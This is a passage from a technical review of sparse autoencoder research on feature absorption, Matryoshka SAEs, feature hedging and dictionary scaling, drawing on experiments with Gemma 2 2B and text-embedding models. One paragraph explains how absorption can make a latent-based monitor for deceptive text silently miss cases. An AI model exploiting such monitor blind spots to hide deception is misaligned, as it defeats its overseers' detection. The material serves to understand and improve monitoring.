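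Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction. Chanin and colleagues switched off each active latent in turn on "short" and measured how far the model's score for the letter S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. When they first removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 and repeated the test, its effect disappeared, so the latent affected the spelling through the component it shared with other S words.

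### Measuring how often it happens

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into an absorption rate, computed letter by letter:

1. Find the latents that detect the letter. Start with the best single latent and add another only if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, so that a clean split such as "l" and "L" does not count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
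3. On each such word, estimate how much every active latent contributes to the model's answer.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next latent's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the count by the number of words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and report that nearby values give similar results. They think the measured rate is probably too low, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction and cases of partial absorption, where the main latent still fires weakly. The toy experiments suggest that partial absorption is common when feature strengths vary.

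They found some absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Shi and colleagues put the average rates across the Gemma Scope SAEs at up to about 0.35. Rates rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. The effect of size is evidence against the conjecture that larger dictionaries approach the true features. A larger dictionary has more room for latents tied to single words, and each of these could activate in place of a general latent in some cases.

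SAEs with a low L0 tended to learn first-letter latents that were precise but missed many words, while those with a high L0 caught more words but made more false detections. No SAE's best latent matched the probe. Chanin and colleagues offer absorption as only a partial explanation for the missed words.

The metric stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, so switching off latents at the word no longer changes the answer. Absorption may well continue in later layers, but this test cannot detect it. Chanin and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies, which would work at any layer but would not show that the model uses the latent. The rate also comes from a single task, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how many of the counted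 cases are false positives. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six other SAE metrics for noise and validity but left this one out because it diagnoses one failure rather than measuring general quality.

### Does training reach the minimum?

The loss argument identifies the solution with the lowest loss, but a trained SAE may not reach it. Plascencia (2026) tested this in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, using a much more crowded synthetic dataset with 256 features in 64 dimensions. About eight features were present at once when none were nested. Plascencia varied the share of features arranged in parent-child pairs, the sparsity penalty and the dictionary size, and trained 200 SAEs across ten combinations of these settings. None of the SAEs recovered all the features or contained a merged latent, defined as one that closely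 matches a mixture of two features, as an absorbing child latent would.

The SAEs learned a dense code with little resemblance to the true features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but 10 to 28 times as many latents were active as there should have been. In the best of the ten settings, only 3.6% of features had a latent of their own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training in one setting changed almost nothing. A further 3,300 SAEs, trained with a more common optimiser over the whole grid of 165 combinations, also produced no recoveries and no merges.

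Plascencia's result is a good reason not to infer the behaviour of trained SAEs directly from the loss. It is weaker evidence against absorption, since the SAEs failed just as completely when no features were nested. Absorption leaves gaps in a general latent, and these SAEs mostly had no general latents. Plascencia also notes that the absence of merges does not prove that training missed the minimum, because the theory that predicts merges covers only two features and an ideal encoder. The experiment used only the basic L1 design, and nesting a feature also made it 32 times rarer, which confounds the effects of nesting and rarity.

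The Gemma Scope SAEs do not seem to be in this state, at least for spelling, where most letters have one or two latents that clearly stand out. Theory also gives reasons to expect absorption even when training does not reach a global minimum. Dorrell's rule that no latent fires only alongside another holds at any local minimum of an idealised dictionary. Dorrell also found that real SAEs satisfy the optimality conditions on their own training data, but less well the more the test data differ from it. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) proves that hierarchies create absorbing solutions where training can settle, because changing only the encoder or only the decoder brings no improvement.

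### Is the probe's direction a feature of the model?

Calling it an error that latent 6510 is inactive on "short" assumes that Gemma represents "starts with S" as a single feature that is present on that word. The probe cannot establish this by itself, because the researchers supplied the labels and training would have produced some direction whether or not such a feature existed. Chanin allows that a concept like "is letter L" may be two features in the model, one for the capital and one for the lowercase. If Gemma stored the spelling of "short" separately from that of other S words, latent 6510 would accurately reflect the model by being inactive on "short".

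The projection experiment is the best evidence against that reading. The probe learned its direction from many S words, and removing that direction from the "short" latent removed its effect on the answer. In a separate test, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. With the best SAEs, at layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer, although it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Gemma therefore seems to use something close to the probe's direction when it spells.

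The case of "short" is convincing, but the exact absorption rates are much less so, because the metric does not repeat the projection step for each word. Its similarity threshold of 0.025 is also very low, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 in magnitude. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin and colleagues detected scored between 0.05 and 0.15, so they are probably not chance matches, but the threshold does little to exclude such matches.

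### Using a latent as a detector

Researchers usually name a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly. This can show that the latent fires correctly, but not which cases it misses. Suppose an auditor monitors a model using a latent that fires on deceptive text. If a more specific latent, such as one for deception about money, has absorbed the general direction, the auditor's latent will not fire on those cases, so its failure to fire does not prove that the feature is absent.

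*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) classes absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity, the general failure of a latent to fire on inputs that it should detect. Absorption differs from other cases in that the SAE's output still contains the missing information. In the toy example, the reconstruction contains the full parent direction even when the parent's latent is off, so an auditor could measure the reconstruction along that direction instead of checking whether the latent fired. This would work less cleanly in a real model, where directions overlap. A linear probe also avoids these missed detections, but training one requires labelled examples of the concept, and part of the appeal of SAEs was that they might find concepts nobody had thought to label.

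## Whether new training methods or larger dictionaries recover the missing features

Absorption lowers the loss of an ordinary SAE, so one remedy is to change the loss to remove that advantage. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to do this. Another remedy is to keep the ordinary loss but use larger dictionaries with more active latents, which Peng and colleagues expect to recover both general and specific features. If either remedy works, splitting and absorption are faults of particular SAEs, and researchers might still be able to find a canonical list of features.

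### Nested dictionaries

*Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) and *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) presented the method independently, under the same name, about a week apart. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues then published a joint paper, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

The latents of a Matryoshka SAE have an order, and several prefixes of the dictionary must each reconstruct the input on their own. Leaving out the terms that control sparsity and revive dead latents, the loss is

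$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \Big(\mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big) \Big\|^2$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix lengths. In the joint paper's main experiment these are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five terms, so they have to cover as much of the input as they can. The last 34,816 contribute to only one term and can specialise.

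Nabeshima's main example comes from a four-layer language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "her", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the closest latent often does not fire on Lily and Sue, which now have their own latents. With 25,000 latents, the closest latent fires only on variants of "she".

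Suppose that the female-words latent belongs to the first prefix, the Lily latent comes later, and their features have perpendicular directions of length 1. When the text mentions Lily, the first prefix must reconstruct the vector without the Lily latent. If the female-words latent fires, the squared error is 1, because only the Lily direction is missing. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Failing to fire on Lily therefore raises the loss, whatever the later latents do. Nabeshima's Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a female-words latent whose activations had a correlation of 0.98 with those of the original latent, and it also had separate latents for Lily and Sue.

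This protection works only if a prefix ends between the general latent and the specific one. Nabeshima drew ten prefix lengths at random for each training batch, always including the full dictionary. A prefix could then end anywhere, but one rarely ended between two neighbouring latents, and Nabeshima suspected that absorption could persist between them. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda fixed five lengths, which divide the dictionary into five blocks, and latents in the same block are not protected from each other. The joint paper compared the two methods on Gemma 2 2B and used fixed lengths, because random ones scored about the same or slightly worse and might complicate training on several GPUs.

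The general latent also has to come first, and a commenter on Nabeshima's post described a case in which it might not. Missing a parent feature that occurs on 30% of inputs at strength 2 adds 1.2 to the average squared error, while missing a child that occurs on 15% at strength 10 adds 15, so the SAE would probably learn the child first and merge the parent into it. The commenter acknowledged that this might never happen in real language models.

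### Results on Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 and compared them with six other designs. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE without nested prefixes. It used one latent per letter, while the BatchTopK SAE used three. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda had earlier found rates of about 0.03 and 0.29 at layer 8, so the improvement appears at both layers.

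The Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. The small loss of reconstruction accuracy is not an argument against the method, because an SAE that represents "female" and "Lily" separately uses two active latents where an absorbing SAE uses one, leaving fewer for everything else at the same L0.

The effect of dictionary size matters more to whether features are canonical. In earlier SAEs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew. As dictionaries grew from roughly 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady on almost all of the benchmarks, while other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption come from a short-sighted training objective, not from basic limits of SAEs.

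In their appendix, they use meta-SAEs to test for composition. For dictionaries of 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK decoder directions and 42% in the Matryoshka ones. Specific latents in the Matryoshka SAE therefore share less with one another, as we would expect if the general directions had moved into their own latents. The lower score does not prove that the Matryoshka latents are atomic.

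Results on board-game models are less encouraging. For networks trained only on chess or Othello moves, researchers can list many board properties and check how many of them an SAE finds. This comes closer than the spelling task to testing whether an SAE recovers a full set of features. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as the other designs when L0 was at most 150 and somewhat worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues attribute the decline to the chess model's small activation vectors, which have only 512 dimensions.

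### Feature hedging

Nesting should produce clean general latents only if small dictionaries learn them. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that they often do not. The researchers trained an SAE with a single latent on two perpendicular features of strength 1, a parent that occurred on 25% of inputs and a child that occurred on a fifth of those. The latent learned the parent's direction plus about a quarter as much of the child's. They call this feature hedging, in which a latent mixes in parts of correlated features that the dictionary is too small to represent separately.

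The latent mixes the parent and child features because this lowers the average reconstruction error. A latent that points exactly along the parent leaves an error of 1 whenever the child is present, or 0.05 on average. Tilting it towards the child makes the reconstruction slightly worse on the 20% of inputs where the parent occurs alone and much better on the 5% where both occur. If we ignore the sparsity penalty and the decoder's offset, the best direction has 0.24 units of the child for each unit of the parent, which cuts the average error to about 0.038. A heavier sparsity penalty does not help, because the child never occurs without the parent, so the tilted latent fires no more often than one that points exactly along the parent.

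The early prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow dictionaries, so hedging affects the latents that nesting is supposed to protect. To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training both the enlarged and the original versions on the same text. They measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along those of the new latents, beyond what random directions would give. The movement was greatest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it never reached zero, even with 65,536. In one case, they added a single latent that came to fire on links to CSS files, which set the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used for such links.

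Hedging is thus worse in narrow dictionaries and absorption is worse in wide ones, and a Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts the child's direction from the parent latent's encoder, so the latent does not fire when the child is present, while hedging adds some of that direction. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix its own weight in the loss, hoping that these opposite distortions would cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix produced nearly perfect latents. On Gemma 2 2B, they gave each prefix about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, which improved several benchmark scores and kept absorption low.

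They also show that a single weight cannot always balance every parent and child. In the toy model, they could tell that 0.25 was the right weight because they already knew the features. A language model's features aren't known in advance, so researchers have to choose the weight based on benchmark scores.

Some commenters under Nabeshima's post argue that hedging may not be an error. Suppose a parent has two children, each present on 40% of the parent's inputs. The inputs then form three clusters, and a latent meaning "one of these three" might reasonably point somewhere between them. Another commenter replied that an SAE should recover the true features at least in toy data, where they are known. The cluster reading makes sense if a latent only has to summarise the data, but it doesn't help someone looking for the units from which the network builds its representations, because where the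 latent points depends on how often each child occurs.

### Who sets the levels?

The joint paper's variations on the design show how much the results depend on the researcher's settings. With three prefixes instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's predictions better but absorbed more. With ten, it absorbed slightly less, but preserved predictions less well and scored lower on interpretability. Weighting each prefix by the number of latents it adds also moved the results back towards those of an ordinary SAE. Bussmann and colleagues say that the exact number of prefixes is not critical, which is reasonable for practical work. It matters more for a canonical list, because the prefix lengths influence which features get a general latent, and those lengths are not derived from the language model.

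Nesting also does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out. Absorption persists in a milder form. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), Matryoshka training reduces the cases in which a parent latent fails to fire, but when parent and child both fire, the parent still tends to fire more weakly when the child fires more strongly.

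Some researchers have since tried to learn the hierarchy. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each more specific latent to a parent during training and lets it fire only when the parent does. On GPT-2 Small, this roughly matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and produced many more parent-child pairs that passed a test of shared meaning, but it left more latents dead. The researcher also still sets the number and size of the levels. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, use no levels and penalise latents with similar directions for dividing activations between them across a batch of inputs. They report less splitting and absorption without the loss of reconstruction accuracy that nesting causes.

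Google DeepMind (2025) used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, a public collection of SAEs and related tools for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. This suggests that the method is useful in practice, but it is little evidence about whether the latents are canonical.

### The case for scale

Peng and colleagues think that ordinary SAEs can recover the missing features without an imposed hierarchy. They begin with a postulate, which is that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ directions from a fixed list of $M$:

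$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

Here $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$ on input $x$. Strengths are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are nonzero for any input. The directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ must also be distinct enough for the vector to determine which features are present.

From this postulate they prove that the list is unique, provided the features occur in every combination of $K$ and at sufficiently varied strengths. Any dictionary that reconstructs every vector exactly must sometimes use at least $K$ entries at once. If it has fewer than $M$ entries in total, it must sometimes use at least $2K$ at once. If it has $M$ entries and never uses more than $K$ at once, it is the same list in a different order. A combined "blue square" latent cannot do better than separate "blue" and "square" latents, because the strengths of the features vary. Canonical features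 therefore exist if the postulate holds, though Peng and colleagues admit that one could also take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

The theorem does not apply directly to real SAEs, which are too small and never reconstruct exactly. The *recovery principle* applies to a smaller dictionary, with $m < M$ latents, that allows the right number of active latents and comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. If no feature occurs only when another does, such a dictionary recovers every feature whose frequency is high enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common features and add rarer ones.

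If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than guaranteed. Another theorem, for families of one parent feature and two children, predicts that a large enough SAE will have a latent that fires whenever the parent is present, as well as a latent for each child.

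### Three predictions

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on two text-embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and Nemotron, which is based on Llama. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts and counted two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

If SAEs recover common features first, many latents in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Comparing the latents' activations instead of their directions gave 60% and 66%.

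SAEs trained on different texts should also share the features that are common in both. Between 26% and 59% of SAE directions matched across pairs of training sets, including a pair with datasets built from Wikipedia in one set and all the others in the second. With principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the median match was 1% and the highest was at most 15%, so similarity between the datasets is unlikely to explain all of the agreement.

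The most surprising prediction is that a parent lost to splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues used hierarchies of word prefixes, places and species, and at every level the best latents appeared in the SAEs with about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. For words beginning with "a" in the Gemini SAEs, the general latent caught these shares of the words with four longer prefixes:

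| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle SAE, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" each contained some of the general "a" direction, much as in absorption. The largest SAE had latents for all four longer prefixes and a general latent with almost no gaps. It also had a chain of increasingly specific latents for music, jazz and John Coltrane.

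### How far the tests reach

The SAEs in that table differ in sparsity as well as size, because Peng and colleagues allowed the largest ones more active latents. When they allowed the smaller ones 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. The parent was therefore probably missing because the smaller SAEs were too sparse, and recovering it may not have required a larger dictionary. This fits the earlier finding that sparser SAEs absorb more, since merging two latents is less useful when an SAE can activate both.

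It also requires the researcher to choose the number of active latents. The recovery principle assumes this number is right, and Peng and colleagues say that knowing when it is right is still an important practical question. They mention a proposal to pick the sparsity at which the learned directions overlap least. That would be a good guide if true features had nearly perpendicular directions, but the directions of a parent feature and its child might overlap in the model itself.

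The 70% figure represents only about 2,900 latents in the smaller SAE, which would make up about 2% of the largest dictionary. A stable core of common features could coexist with a large, unstable remainder, which would fit the low overlap that Paulo and Belrose found between large SAEs trained with different seeds. The recovery principle allows for such a remainder because it doesn't guarantee that rare features are recovered, but an inventory of features would have to include them.

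The similarity threshold is also lenient. Measured against the largest SAE's directions, the "ab" latent in the 2,048-latent SAE was a mixture of 0.85 parts "ab" and 0.36 parts "a". Those two directions are probably close to perpendicular, so the mixture would easily pass as a match for the pure "ab" direction. A latent can therefore persist across sizes without having been atomic in the smaller SAE. The choice of threshold also affects the comparison between the two embedding models, where lowering the required correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the number of latents with matching activations from about 11,000 to 27,000.

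Most of the evidence for splitting and absorption comes from language models' activations at individual tokens, not from text embeddings. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test. Until someone runs that test, their results are only indirect evidence about the SAEs that Leask and colleagues studied.

The postulate that a network builds its vectors from a finite list of parts remains an assumption. Successful predictions make it more plausible, but frequent patterns in the data could also produce stable latents in a network that does not work this way. Some representations, such as those of dates and colours, look curved or multidimensional. Peng and colleagues show that a small set of linear features can reproduce such shapes, so the shapes are compatible with the postulate, but this does not show that the network uses those features.

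Even under the postulate, canonical features would fall short of what Leask and colleagues asked for. When a child feature always occurs with its parent, as "Einstein" does with "scientist", the child's direction is not unique, and only the inputs on which each feature is present are fixed. Those inputs might be enough for someone who wants to know which concepts a model represents, but they would not determine a single direction to add or remove when changing the model's behaviour.
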